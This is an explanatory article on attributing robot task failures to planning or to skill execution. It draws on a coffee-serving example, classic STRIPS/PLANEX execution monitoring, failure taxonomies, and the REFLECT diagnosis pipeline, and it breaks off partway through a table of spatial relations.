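# Tracing a robot's task failure to its plan or to its execution

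## How a robot divides a task into a plan and skills

Many robots that take instructions in ordinary language work in two stages. First, a planner, today often a language model, turns the instruction into an ordered list of steps. The robot then carries out the steps one at a time using skills. A skill is a routine or learned policy for one kind of action, such as picking up a cup. A task may fail because the plan has the wrong steps, order or targets, or because a skill did not do its step. Stage attribution means judging which stage caused the failure.

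*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-assistance robot whose task planner converts a user's request into a sequence drawn from four skills: driving between rooms, speaking, asking a person for help, and recommending a pizza from the ingredients available. The alternative design is a single learned model that turns sensor data into outputs close to motor signals, without producing a readable list of steps in between.

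### One cup of coffee

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, a framework for explaining robot failures, include a task called "serve coffee" in their simulated kitchen. Its success condition, the stated test by which the whole task counts as done, is that "a clean mug is filled with coffee and on top of the countertop". Their planner can use actions such as pick up, put in, put on and toggle on, and the robot can hold only one object at a time. Leaving out the driving, a reasonable plan in that vocabulary has five steps:

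| Step | Subgoal (true afterwards) | Precondition (true beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the mug | Mug in gripper | Gripper empty, mug within reach |
| 2. Put the mug in the coffee machine | Mug under the outlet | Mug in gripper, space under the outlet free |
| 3. Turn on the machine | Mug full of coffee | Mug under the outlet |
| 4. Pick up the mug | Full mug in gripper | Gripper empty, mug within reach |
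| 5. Put the mug on the countertop | Full mug on countertop | Mug in gripper, room on the countertop |

A subgoal is the state of the world that a step should bring about. A precondition is what must hold before a skill can be expected to work. This plan has no step for washing the mug, so if the mug starts out dirty, the robot can reach every subgoal and still fail the task. In the real-kitchen version of the same task, Liu and colleagues leave the word "clean" out of the success condition, so the robot would succeed even with a dirty mug.

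The success condition for making coffee varies between papers. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) requires a full mug on the table, so a mug left on the countertop would fail. The planner isn't told this condition and receives only the user's request. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) uses commands such as "make me coffee", which several end states would satisfy, so people had to score every run by hand. A planner may therefore produce a sensible list of steps for a different goal from the one the evaluators had in mind.

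The planner also needs some description of the scene. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the prompt instructs the model to inspect a camera image first and to insert any missing prerequisite before the step that depends on it, such as opening a closed container before placing something inside. Grounding is the linking of a word in the instruction or plan to a particular object or place. In a worked example from a prompt in *LookPlanGraph* (2025), the robot is told to make Tom a coffee and leave it in his room. It looks around the kitchen, finds an object labelled cup-1 on the table and another labelled coffee_machine-1, and later steps refer to those labels. If there were two cups on the table, the word "cup" would be ambiguous, and a wrong choice would send a working grasping skill to the wrong object.

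One subgoal in the table depends on something other than the robot. After the robot presses the button, the machine takes about half a minute to fill the mug. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls such events exogenous processes, meaning changes that continue on their own once their conditions hold, and gives its planner an explicit waiting action for them. If the plan left out the wait, the robot could perform every movement correctly and still lift a half-full mug.

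Below the plan, the information changes in kind. Liang and colleagues treat a skill as a controller that sits above low-level actions such as motor torques. Mitrevski and Salunke (2026), in *COFFAIL*, a dataset of coffee-preparation skills on a two-armed robot, give a simple learned example for picking up a cup. At each moment $t$ the policy $\pi$ receives a camera image $I_t$ and outputs a small displacement of the gripper, $\hat{a}_t = \pi(I_t)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between these outputs and the movements $a_t$ in successful demonstrations:

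$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t \rVert^2$$

The image is the only input. The policy has no access to the instruction, to the next step or to the reason anyone wants the cup, and the training objective contains no term for whether the cup ended up in the gripper. (Mitrevski and Salunke offer the policy as an illustration, with plots of predicted against demonstrated movement, so it gives no grasp success rate.)

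The planner, in turn, lacks physical detail. The plan records "mug in gripper" as true or false, but a mug can sit in a gripper at many angles. *MobiAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long household tasks, lists a mismatch at the handoff between skills among the system's failure modes. One skill ends with the arm in a position unlike those in the next skill's training data, and the next skill goes wrong. In the coffee plan, step 1 would be marked complete and the robot would have a collision in step 2.

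A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It can serve as the planner, or it can check facts. Liang and colleagues write each yes-or-no fact as a short program that queries a VLM about the robot's camera view. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes an image and an instruction and directly outputs actions the robot can execute, according to *FailSafe* (2025). A VLA can work as one skill under a planner ("pick up the mug"), or it can receive the whole instruction ("serve coffee"), in which case there may be no list of steps.

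### Why the division matters for repair

When the plan is wrong, the robot needs a new one. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), a language model planned tasks by choosing from a list of short skills. For toast, it gave a sound sequence: put the toast in the toaster, take it out, and put it on the plate. Given a looser request for a cocktail, it planned to put the liquid in a mixer and the leaf and ice in a separate shaker, then pour the drink from the mixer, which left out the leaf and ice. Pouring better or repeating the same steps would not fix this.

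A failed skill needs a different repair, which depends on why it failed. If the mug slipped once, a retry may be enough. If the gripper always closes a centimetre too high, the motion has to change, and a learned policy may need more training data. Mitrevski and Salunke hope eventually to use diagnosis to tell operators which additional data would make a particular skill more robust. Replanning helps little when the motion itself is at fault. *Atomic Policy* (2026) classifies the errors that ended unsuccessful trials in 300 real-robot runs. It notes that replanning can select a new action or retry a failed step, but that stacking objects still requires enough precision from the low-level policy. On a task of spelling words with letter blocks, explicit guidance about targets and phases raised scores and changed the most common failure from choosing or ordering letters wrongly to handling them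 badly. So repairing one stage can improve results even if most of the remaining failures then occur in the other.

Sometimes the name of the failed action suggests the wrong fix. Liu and colleagues show a run in which the robot could not put the mug in the coffee machine because another cup was already there. Given that explanation, the language-model planner added a step to move the cup before continuing; without it, the planner repeated the original plan. Although the failed step was a placing step, the arm's movement did not need correcting. Some other failures cannot be fixed by changing either the plan or the movement. *FLARE* (2026), which trains robots to recover from their mistakes, excludes situations such as a toppled coffee machine that is too large for the gripper to set upright.

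### Execution monitoring before language models

*Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, an early paper connected with the Stanford Research Institute, explains that a robot's software cannot fully model an external environment, so the robot has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. The institute's robot at the time was a battery-powered wheeled vehicle with a push bar and a television camera. A program named STRIPS made its plans by searching for a sequence of actions and proving, in a logical model of the rooms, that each action's preconditions would hold when the robot reached that action.

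Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, added PLANEX1, a program to supervise the execution. For each point in an $n$-step plan PLANEX1 computes a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. It starts from the end. The last kernel, $K_{n+1}$, contains the statements that prove the task done. Each earlier one follows from its successor:

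$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i)$$

where $P_i$ holds the statements that prove the preconditions of action $i$, and $A_i$ the statements that action $i$ makes true. Before every action PLANEX1 looks for the latest kernel that is currently true and resumes the plan there. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

In the coffee plan, suppose the mug slips in step 4 but stays upright in the machine. The kernel for step 5 is false because the gripper holds no mug, but the kernel for step 4 is still true, so the robot tries step 4 again. If the coffee spills and the mug remains under the outlet, the robot goes back to step 3. If the mug rolls out of reach, no kernel holds and the robot replans. No step in the plan cleans the mug, so the condition "the mug is clean" passes back through every kernel to the first. If the mug were dirty, a monitor that could detect the dirt would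 reject the plan before the arm moved.

Fikes traces an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a faulty map. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box missing from the map, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries the same action again by another route. It then finds that the first box is not where the map had it. A second photograph corrects the position and shows that the box is already next to its target, so PLANEX1 skips the push. Finally, a door marked open turns out to be closed, no kernel holds, and STRIPS plans a new route through two other doors. Faulty information caused all three problems, but the remedies were different (a retry, a skipped push and a new plan), and PLANEX1 did not have to identify the cause to choose among them.

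That economy has drawbacks. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists three questions that the later version, PLANEX, must be able to answer at every step: whether the plan so far has produced the expected results, which portion should run next, and whether that portion can run in the current state of the world. None of these questions covers why a result is missing. The 1971 algorithm as printed also sets no limit on repeats, so a robot whose gripper could never close on the mug would keep trying for as long as the kernel stayed true.

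The early monitors also depended on accurate observations. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumed that new information would reach the monitor already expressed as logical statements, which leaves open how to derive such statements from a camera image. In 1998 De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, defined execution monitoring as the robot's process of observing discrepancies between the world and its internal representation, and recovering from them. In their example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "Rome" or "Paris" while another agent, sometimes a malicious one, moves blocks about. After each action the monitor checks for outside interference. If the interference threatens the program's success, a small planner works out how to correct the problem, and the robot then resumes.

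De Giacomo and colleagues assumed that every discrepancy came from an outside action and that the robot observed all such actions. The first assumption is a large one for tracing a failure to the plan or its execution, because it rules out failures of the robot's own skills. If a block slipped from the gripper, the slip would have to be attributed to an outside action. In a published discussion of the paper, they agreed that always-correct sensing was also unrealistic.

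### Human helpers and language-model planners

Other research focuses on the person helping a stuck robot. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that fails to pick up a screw. The helper should move the container if the screw is too far away, or clear the view if the robot cannot see it. The message "I could not pick up the screw" fits both cases. Their system therefore runs checks before and after actions so that the robot can report which assumption failed, and it retries the screw-detection routine at most three times. Love and colleagues add that users rarely know how a robot's software is organised, so they tend to ask broad questions, such as why it did not go to the kitchen. A person or a program must then work out which component the answer concerns.

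Researchers began using language models as planners around 2022. Liu and colleagues cite a group of papers from that year in which the models broke abstract instructions into steps that an agent could execute. This made planning more flexible, since nobody has to write "serve coffee" in predicate calculus, but the plans no longer came with a proof, which STRIPS had provided and PLANEX had used to build its kernels. A language model's list of steps may also include an action the robot does not have, so Liu and colleagues match each generated step to the closest available action. They also observe that earlier self-correcting planners assumed accurate feedback about one or a few actions at a time, which is roughly what Wilkins had assumed in 1984.

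### Detecting, locating and attributing a failure

Papers on robot failure often conflate tasks that need different evidence. Detecting a failure means establishing only that something went wrong, and comparing the final scene with the success condition can be enough. Locating the failure means finding when it happened. In a water-boiling run described by Liu and colleagues, the robot dropped the pot at 00:36 on its way to the stove, but the check failed only at 00:44, when the robot tried to put the pot down. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), which tests agents that revise a robot's program after a failure, finds that the step that needs repair can come well before the run halts. Records of what each skill returned and changed exposed one such earlier error and raised success on held-out tests to 90%. More detailed records of motion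 alone missed decisions that involved no motion, such as those about perception.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses a rule to locate the error behind each failure. Its baseline robot failed in 81 of 100 simulated runs. For each failed run, the reviewers set aside any error from which the robot recovered within its next three replanning attempts, then took the earliest remaining error that prevented completion. If the robot never gets hold of the mug, the reviewers choose the grasp and ignore the later attempt to put the mug down.

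Knowing when a failure occurred does not establish whether the plan or its execution caused it. If a grasp fails at step 1, the fingers may have slipped, or the planner may have sent the arm to a cup that was glued to a display stand. Datasets can also leave the cause unclear. *COFFAIL* contains 79 successful and 48 anomalous episodes, and people marked where each anomaly starts and ends, which is useful for detecting and locating anomalies. But every episode shows a single skill, with no plan that could have been wrong, and some of the anomalies are missing objects or blocked cameras, which the skill may not have caused.

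Mistakes in detecting whether a step is complete can also make later steps fail. *MobiAgent* reports cases in which this happened after its checking model judged an unfinished step complete, often because something blocked the view or the check came at the wrong moment. In the coffee task, the mug might never leave the counter even though the record shows step 1 as done. The first visible sign of trouble would be coffee running into a machine with no mug in it at step 3, and an engineer who trusted the record would start by investigating that step.

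## What counts as a planning failure and what counts as an execution failure

To judge whether the plan or a skill caused a failure, an engineer needs to know what each skill was supposed to do. A written description can state the skill's precondition and the effect that should be true when the skill ends. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives the example of a skill for opening a door, where the precondition is that the door is unlocked and closed, and the effect is that it is no longer closed.

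An execution failure occurs when a skill's precondition holds but the skill doesn't produce its specified effect. A planning failure occurs when every skill whose precondition holds produces its specified effect, but a later precondition or the success condition of the whole task doesn't hold. Suppose a robot pulls at a door and the door stays shut. If the door was locked, it is a planning failure, because the skill's description doesn't cover locked doors and the plan should have included a step to unlock it. If the door was unlocked and the gripper slid off the handle, it is an execution failure.

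*CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, describes a system that repairs plans written by a language model. The paper calls a false precondition a precondition error. In one run, a robot preparing for someone's jog had to pick up an energy drink while its only gripper was holding a cap. The grasping skill worked, but the robot could not use it until the gripper was free. The language model added steps to walk to the door and leave the cap there first.

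A plan can also satisfy every precondition and still be wrong. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, separates immediate failures, which violate a precondition and block the action, from latent failures, which violate no precondition and give no sign at the time. Trying to chop without first fetching the knife is an immediate failure, while the dirty mug in the coffee plan would be a latent one. A robot that replans only when something blocks it will miss latent failures, and some of them are irreversible. Raman and colleagues' results suggest that plans can often be executable but wrong. They report near-perfect executability, which measures whether every step's preconditions are met, but in a simulated household their method scored only 49.63% on correctness as judged by people.

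Konidaris and colleagues handle both kinds of planning failure with one device. They treat the goal as a final action that does nothing and can start only in a state where the goal holds, so the success condition becomes one more precondition. They can then check a whole plan before the robot moves. Let $Z_0$ be the set of states in which the robot might start, and $I_i$ the set of states that satisfy the precondition of step $i$. For each skill $o_i$ in turn, the check computes

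$$Z_i = \mathrm{Im}(Z_{i-1}, o_i)$$

which is the set of states that could result from running $o_i$ in any state in $Z_{i-1}$. The plan is feasible if and only if

$$Z_{i-1} \subseteq I_i \quad \text{for every step } i$$

Every state the robot could be in after one step must allow the next step to start. For skills that affect only a few things, the calculation leaves everything else unchanged, so opening the fridge does not move the egg inside it.

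The check needs only the start states and the skill descriptions. An engineer can therefore also run it after a failure, without a record of what the arm did, to find out whether the plan would have worked if every skill had behaved as described.

### Wrong descriptions and outside changes

The definition of a planning failure needs a further condition, that the skills' stated effects would not have guaranteed the missing precondition. Without it, the definition would include a case where the robot opens the fridge, a person closes it, and the robot then reaches for the egg. Every skill that ran produced its effect and a later precondition was false, but the plan was sound and correcting it would make little sense. The check on paper shows whether this condition holds. If the plan passes the check and every skill produced its stated effect, but a precondition was still false, either something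 outside the robot changed the world or one of the descriptions was wrong. For example, a fridge skill that leaves the door open but knocks the egg to the floor has an incomplete description.

A wrong description of a skill's conditions can also look like an execution failure. Konidaris and colleagues' robot had to fetch a bottle from a cupboard with a light inside. The light washed out the printed markers the robot used to see the bottle, so the picking-up skill could run only with the light off. Their system learned this condition from experience. A person writing the description by hand might have listed only an open cupboard and an empty gripper, and the skill would then have seemed broken whenever the robot tried it with the light on.

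*Fail2Progress* (2025) gives robots a way to test for wrong descriptions of a skill's effects. A learned model predicts how objects will be arranged after each skill, and the robot compares the prediction with what it observes. When the two differ, it also simulates the skill. If the simulated effects match the real ones, the skill behaved as physics would predict, so the robot attributes the failure to an incorrect prediction. This test is only as good as the simulator, which may misjudge friction or weight. *EvoPlan* (2026), by contrast, takes the effects of each action from a fixed file and does not certify them skill by skill. In its published pseudocode, the program checks the preconditions and the route, sends the robot off and then records the listed effects as true. A wrong entry could therefore go unnoticed until some later action failed.

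Liu and colleagues assume that the rest of the environment stays still while the robot works, whereas the 1998 block-stacking monitor was built on the assumption that outside actions caused every discrepancy. An engineer who makes neither assumption can look for outside changes by comparing the recorded state at the end of one step with the state at the start of the next. If the fridge was open when the door skill finished and closed when the arm reached for the egg, something closed it in between. The comparison doesn't help when the disturbance comes during a skill, for example if someone knocks the arm halfway through a grasp.

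Some skill descriptions include the probability that the skill will have its intended effect. To open a picnic cooler, Konidaris and colleagues' robot lifted the lid with its left arm and pushed it open with its right. In one of thirteen attempts it pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut, so the learned description gives the skill a success probability of 0.9231. The bounce would be an execution failure if the description had listed "cooler open" as a certain effect, but with the probability included, an occasional bounce is part of normal behaviour. If outcomes were independent, a plan with ten such steps in a row and no retries would succeed only about 45% of the time ($0.9231^{10}$), even though every skill performed as described. It seems reasonable to call such a plan's failure a planning failure, provided that the planner had access to the probability and could have added checks and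 retries.

### The egg in the closed fridge

Liu and colleagues discuss a run in which a robot is supposed to fry an egg but has no egg to put in the pan. A simplified version of their method reported only the missing egg. The full method traced the failure to the picking-up step and gave the cause as "fridge was closed". That is more useful, but it doesn't explain why the fridge was closed.

In one version of the story, the failure is a planning failure because the plan has no step for opening the fridge. The start states include a closed door, but the picking-up skill requires an open one, so the plan fails the check at the picking-up step no matter how good the robot's grasping skill is.

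In the other version, the plan contains the step, the robot pulls at the handle, and the door does not move. The door skill's precondition held (the door was closed and the gripper was empty), but its expected effect did not follow. This is an execution failure at the door step, even though the robot may not stop until it tries to pick up the egg. Rewriting the plan would help little unless the new plan included another attempt at the door.

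The robot ends both runs at a closed fridge with an empty gripper, so a label based on the last action cannot separate them. Liu and colleagues' method is based on whether each subgoal was achieved. If the plan omitted opening the door, the egg subgoal would be unmet, and the method would still analyze the execution. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* mostly labels a crashed program by the error message from the first step that raised one, and warns that its categories mark where a failure becomes observable. If the door skill failed without raising an error, both runs would get the label of the picking-up step.

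*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the label "missing action" when the robot omitted or skipped a required action, but not when it attempted the action and failed to execute it. This rule separates planning failures from execution failures, and an annotator can apply it with a log of attempted actions. With only a video, the annotator would have to see whether the robot attempted the action, for example whether its arm reached for a door handle. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which labels recorded robot behaviour, has an "indeterminate" category for cases that the recording doesn't settle, such as when something hides the decisive interaction from the camera.

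In a third version, a separate perception program wrongly reports that the fridge is open, so the planner leaves out the opening step. The plan is correct given that report, but the description of the starting state is wrong, so the perception program needs fixing. If a single vision-language model both looks at the image and writes the plan, the same missing step is a planning failure, because judging whether the door is open is part of the planner's task.

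### The right room, but out of reach

Suppose a plan tells the robot to drive to the kitchen and pick up the mug. The base stops just inside the door, two metres from the counter, so the arm cannot reach the mug.

Suppose a robot drives to the kitchen to pick up a mug and stops too far away to reach it. If the driving skill's specified effect is "robot in the kitchen", the skill achieved it. The precondition of the next step, "mug within reach", was false, and nothing in the skill descriptions guaranteed it. This is a planning failure, because the planner should have added a step for approaching the counter. If the specified effect is "robot within reach of the named object", the driving skill did not achieve it, and the same stop is an execution failure. If the robot has no skill for moving closer, no plan could have worked, and engineers have to add that skill.

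The difficulty is deciding what a word such as "at" covers. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a symbol named AtTable13. The symbol gets its meaning only from a test that the robot can run in its current state to determine whether it is close enough to that table. Designers or a learning program set the boundary for "close enough", and they can set it badly. A boundary that is adequate for reporting the robot's location may be far too generous for grasping.

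Loose boundaries also produce plans that succeed by luck. If the driving skill may stop anywhere in the kitchen, only some of its possible stopping places are beside the mug. Konidaris and colleagues' check rejects this plan because every possible result of driving must allow the next step. The plan is therefore faulty even when the robot happens to stop beside the mug. The researchers advise designing skills that work like funnels, which can start from many states and reliably end in a small set from which the likely next skills can begin.

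### The wrong object

Suppose a person asks for "my glasses", meaning spectacles, and the robot brings a drinking glass. If the planner misread the word and wrote a step for picking up drinking_glass-1, this is a planning failure, because the grasping skill did what the step required but the plan had the wrong target. If the planner wrote "pick up the spectacles" and the skill's own vision system selected a drinking glass, it is an execution failure, because the skill did not achieve the step's intended effect.

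The failure is harder to classify if the planner copied the word "glasses" into the step. The skill then had to choose a meaning, and it succeeded under one reading of the word. Whether the planner should have resolved the ambiguity depends on what the designers expected of it. Some robots have a separate grounding component that chooses the meaning instead of the planner or the grasping skill.

Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the robot put a pot of water on the fourth stove burner and turned on the second, and they classify it as a planning failure. The written plan contains the steps "put pot on stove burner" and "toggle on stove burner", without burner numbers. Both steps succeeded as written, and a better plan would have required the same burner for both, so the label fits the definition. But some part of the system chose burner four and then burner two. If that part was supposed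 to keep track of earlier choices, fixing it matters more than fixing the plan.

### Plans that no motion can realise

A plan may appear correct at the planning level and still be physically impossible to carry out. Suppose the mug is within reach and the gripper is empty, but boxes surround the mug so closely that every path for the arm hits one of them. By the definition, this is an execution failure, because the stated precondition held and the mug did not end up in the gripper, even though no controller could have succeeded.

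Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied the general form of this problem in planners that first solve a simplified version of a task and then fill in the details. A planning hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. The hierarchies they analysed simplify a problem by dropping some of the actions' preconditions. A dropped precondition, such as "nothing blocks the path", can make an abstract plan unusable.

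In a longer treatment, Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, note that the property is a strong requirement and that practical hierarchies often lack it. They model the problem with a probability $p$ that the planner can refine a given abstract solution to the next level. The property corresponds to $p = 1$. If a plan has $B$ possible refinements, and each is good with probability $p$ independently of the others, then the probability that none of them is good is

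$$(1-p)^B$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $B = 5$, this is about 17%. If the refinements must continue for a second level, the probability that no good chain reaches the bottom is

$$\left(1 - p + p(1-p)^B\right)^B$$

or about 24% with the same numbers. So even a planner that makes no mistakes in its own vocabulary will sometimes produce a dead end. In a system that can go back and try another abstract plan, the dead end costs time but need not make the task fail. The question of stage attribution arises when the system commits to the first plan.

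The surrounded mug seems best diagnosed as a case of wrong description, since the picking-up skill had a precondition that nobody wrote down. *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021) treats a similar case this way. A red object stands among others, and every path to it causes a collision. The system treats this as a violation of the precondition for picking up, identifies the conditions responsible (the blue object obstructs the path, or the green one does), and passes them to the high-level planner, which can look for a plan that deals with the obstruction. Once the descriptions contain this condition, a plan that ignores the obstructing object is a planning failure, even though the scene and the arm have not changed.

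Adding the condition in advance is not always possible. Konidaris and colleagues point out that whether a grasp can work depends on the exact geometry in front of the robot, and that the precondition may be hard or even impossible to compute. One alternative is to run a motion planner and report the result back. *EvoPlan* does this for driving, where the program that moves the robot returns a fact such as "route blocked" to the symbolic planner when no route is available. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model to spot likely obstructions in an image before planning starts. This greatly reduced planning time in three test domains and in some cases eliminated the dead ends.

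Other researchers classify the same event as a motion failure. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) groups a path blocked by another object and a lemon that the arm could not reach under failures of motion planning and inverse kinematics (the calculation of joint angles that would bring the gripper to a given position). This category accurately records which program returned the error, but an engineer can't tell from it whether to improve the motion planner, move the obstacle first or park the base somewhere else.

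### How published taxonomies draw the line

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks both plans and completed steps. The paper defines a planning error as an incorrect division of the task into subtasks and an execution error as a failure to complete a subtask. It lists five types of planning failure: the wrong object, the wrong placement or object state, the wrong order, a missing subtask, and subtasks that contradict each other. It lists four types of execution failure in simulation: the gripper does not close, the correct object ends up in the wrong place or state, the robot handles the wrong object, or the robot misses the correct object because its positioning is inaccurate.

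"Wrong object" and "wrong placement" can appear in both lists without contradiction because Pacaud and colleagues compare different things in each case. For planning, their model compares the plan with the instruction and an image of the starting scene. For execution, it compares images from before and after a step with the text of that step. If a user asks for spectacles and the plan is to fetch a drinking glass, the plan is wrong, but a robot that fetches the drinking glass has executed it correctly.

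Their failures based on real robot recordings are of two types. In the first, the before and after images stay the same, but the description of the step changes so that it no longer matches what the robot did. A successful movement then counts as an execution failure only because the text changed. In the second, the starting image replaces the final one, so the robot appears to have made no progress.

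Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, classify failures by the quantity that went wrong. For each stage $S_i$ of a task they specify a correct gripper position $p_i$, orientation $q_i$, degree of closure $G_i$, object $b_i$ and time $t_i$. A tilde marks what the robot actually did. Their six types fall into three levels:

| Level | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Step omission | A required stage $S_k$ is missing |
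| Task planning | Wrong object | $\tilde{b}_i \neq b_i$ |
| Motion planning | Position deviation | $\tilde{p}_i = p_i + \delta p_i$ |
| Motion planning | Orientation deviation | $\tilde{q}_i = \delta q_i \otimes q_i$ (an unwanted rotation) |
| Execution control | Grasping error | $\tilde{G}_i < G_i$ |
| Execution control | Timing error | $\tilde{t}_i = t_i \pm \delta t$ |

In this scheme, a wrong object always counts as a task-planning error, whichever component chose it. This is partly because Lu and colleagues have vision-language-action models in mind, which may have no separate planner. Their middle level also doesn't correspond directly to either planning or execution. A position deviation can come from limited spatial reasoning or from translating the instruction poorly into a pose. Under the definitions based on preconditions and effects, it would usually be an execution failure.

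*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what engineers must adapt when a model moves to a robot with a different body. It sorts causes of failure into four groups. Failures of semantics and perception include misunderstood instructions and misidentified objects. Failures of robot data and interfaces arise when the model's output format does not suit the new robot's controls. Failures of correspondence between bodies include targets that the new robot cannot reach. The last group, execution on the new robot, covers unstable contact, unsafe motion and failure to resume after a stop.

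The table below applies the three taxonomies to five events. "Nearest" marks a reading of a definition that does not mention the event itself.

| Event | Pacaud and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Domae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan omits opening the fridge | Planning: missing subtask | Task planning: step omission | Semantics and perception (nearest) |
| Robot picks up the wrong object | Planning or execution, depending on the text of the step | Task planning: wrong object | Semantics and perception |
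| Target lies beyond the arm's reach | Execution: inaccurate positioning (nearest) | Motion planning: position deviation (nearest) | Correspondence between bodies |
| Mug slips from the gripper | Execution: inaccurate positioning (nearest) | Execution control: grasping error | Execution on the target robot |
| Robot lifts the mug before it is full | Planning: missing subtask, if waiting is a step | Execution control: timing error | Execution on the target robot (nearest) |

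The taxonomies classify the slipping mug and the missing fridge step in mostly the same way. They differ on events where one component passes information to another, such as a word, a position or when to start. For example, lifting the mug when it is only half full is a planning failure if the robot has an explicit waiting action and the plan omits it, but an execution failure if the lifting skill is supposed to choose when to lift.

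Domae and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people find such boundaries difficult. Three researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by what the robots share and by the stage at which the main adaptation work remains. All three agreed on the shared element for 16 of the 21, but on the stage for only 10. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 for the shared element and 0.33 for the stage. Most disagreements about the stage were between two neighbouring stages, aligning the controls and handling the contact that follows, and the researchers resolved them by adopting a priority rule. They were sorting methods rather than failures, so the figures do not measure how consistently people label failed runs.

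### Whether the label is more than a convention

Whether a failure is labeled as planning or execution depends on how the designers divided the work. In each of the hard cases, changing the description of a component changed the label, even though the robot did the same thing. When the base stopped out of reach, for example, a few words about where driving should end changed the label from planning to execution.

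Whether a failure counts as planning or execution can depend on how engineers describe the robot's skills. A team could define one skill called "serve coffee" whose specified effect is the task's success condition, so the plan would have a single step and almost every failure would count as an execution failure. Almost every failure would instead count as a planning failure if the only specified effect of each skill were that the arm moved. If engineers can get any answer they like by rewriting the descriptions, it's fair to ask whether there is a fact about which kind of failure occurred.

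A failure's label can guide repair even if a different division between planning and execution would change it. Suppose the engineers have already declared that the driving skill must stop within 60 centimetres of the named object. They can measure whether it did so on a particular run, and two people with the same descriptions and the same record should reach the same verdict. If the robot stopped too far away, the driving skill needs to change. If the declared result was only "robot in the kitchen", the planner needs an approach step. Either repair could get the mug into the gripper. Without a declaration, the people who maintain the planner and those who maintain the driving skill may each expect the other group to handle the last two metres.

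This reply works only if the declaration comes before the failure and refers to things that the robot or an observer can check. People could disagree afterwards about whether the robot was "near the counter". Some divisions are also better than others. Konidaris and colleagues' funnel-shaped skills make planning simpler, but someone has to build controllers that reliably end in a small set of states, and the final position of the hand in a motion-planned grasp may depend heavily on the surroundings. The team with the single "serve coffee" skill has gained nothing, because it still needs finer descriptions to find out what went wrong inside that skill.

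Labeling a failure as planning or execution identifies what needs repair, but not whether the component at fault had the information to avoid the failure. In Raman and colleagues' system, the language model that writes the plan is not explicitly given the skills' preconditions. At most, it receives an error message about a violated precondition after an action fails. A plan that violates a precondition is still a planning failure, because the plan has to change, but the sensible improvement may be to give the model more information at the start rather than replace it with a better planner.

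A run can also contain two defects. Domae and colleagues allow for a primary and a secondary cause, such as when a gripper slips and the shared model also did not account for how the new hand makes contact. In the coffee task, the robot might drop a mug that was dirty from the start. The drop is an execution failure and ends the run, but checking the plan on paper shows that it had no step for washing the mug. If an engineer stopped at the first label and repaired only the grip, the robot would still serve coffee in a dirty mug.

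## How REFLECT turns sensor records into a diagnosis

REFLECT diagnoses a failed run from its recording. A program converts the recording to text, and a language model uses the text to explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues presented the system at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023, with GPT-4 as the language model. Researchers who built later systems have compared them with REFLECT or reused its data.

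### Converting the recording into text

The recording contains sound, colour images with depth, and readings of the robot's state. REFLECT summarises it at three levels, from single moments to whole steps of the plan.

At the most detailed level, REFLECT describes each moment as a scene graph, which lists objects, their states and the spatial relations between them, such as "pot inside sink". To build the graph, REFLECT uses a detector to outline the objects in the camera image, then uses depth readings to turn each outline into a three-dimensional cloud of points. The graph also includes the robot, with a special relation for anything inside its gripper. To keep the text short, the graph covers only objects involved in the plan and objects spatially related to them.

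Object states come from fixed lists. In the real kitchen, a mug can be "filled with coffee" or "empty". The program crops the image to the mug and uses CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors, to measure how well each phrase fits. It labels sounds in much the same way. After discarding the quiet stretches, it picks for each remaining clip $s$ the best-matching label $l^*$ from a list $L$:

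$$l^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{l \in L} \frac{f_1(s) \cdot f_2(l)}{\lVert f_1(s) \rVert \, \lVert f_2(l) \rVert}$$

Here $f_1$ turns a clip into a vector and $f_2$ does the same for a label. The score is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. This formula always assigns a label, so a noise that is not on the list gets a wrong one. Sound is useful because the camera misses some events, such as an object falling out of view or a burner lighting under a pot.

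Spatial relations depend on thresholds that Liu and colleagues set by hand. In the table below, A and B are two objects. For the directional relations, the program takes the vector from B's centre to A's centre in the camera's frame, where $x$ points right and $y$ points up, and scales it to length one.

| Relation of A to B | Gap between the objects | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Under 5 cm | Over 50% of A's points lie within the convex hull of B |
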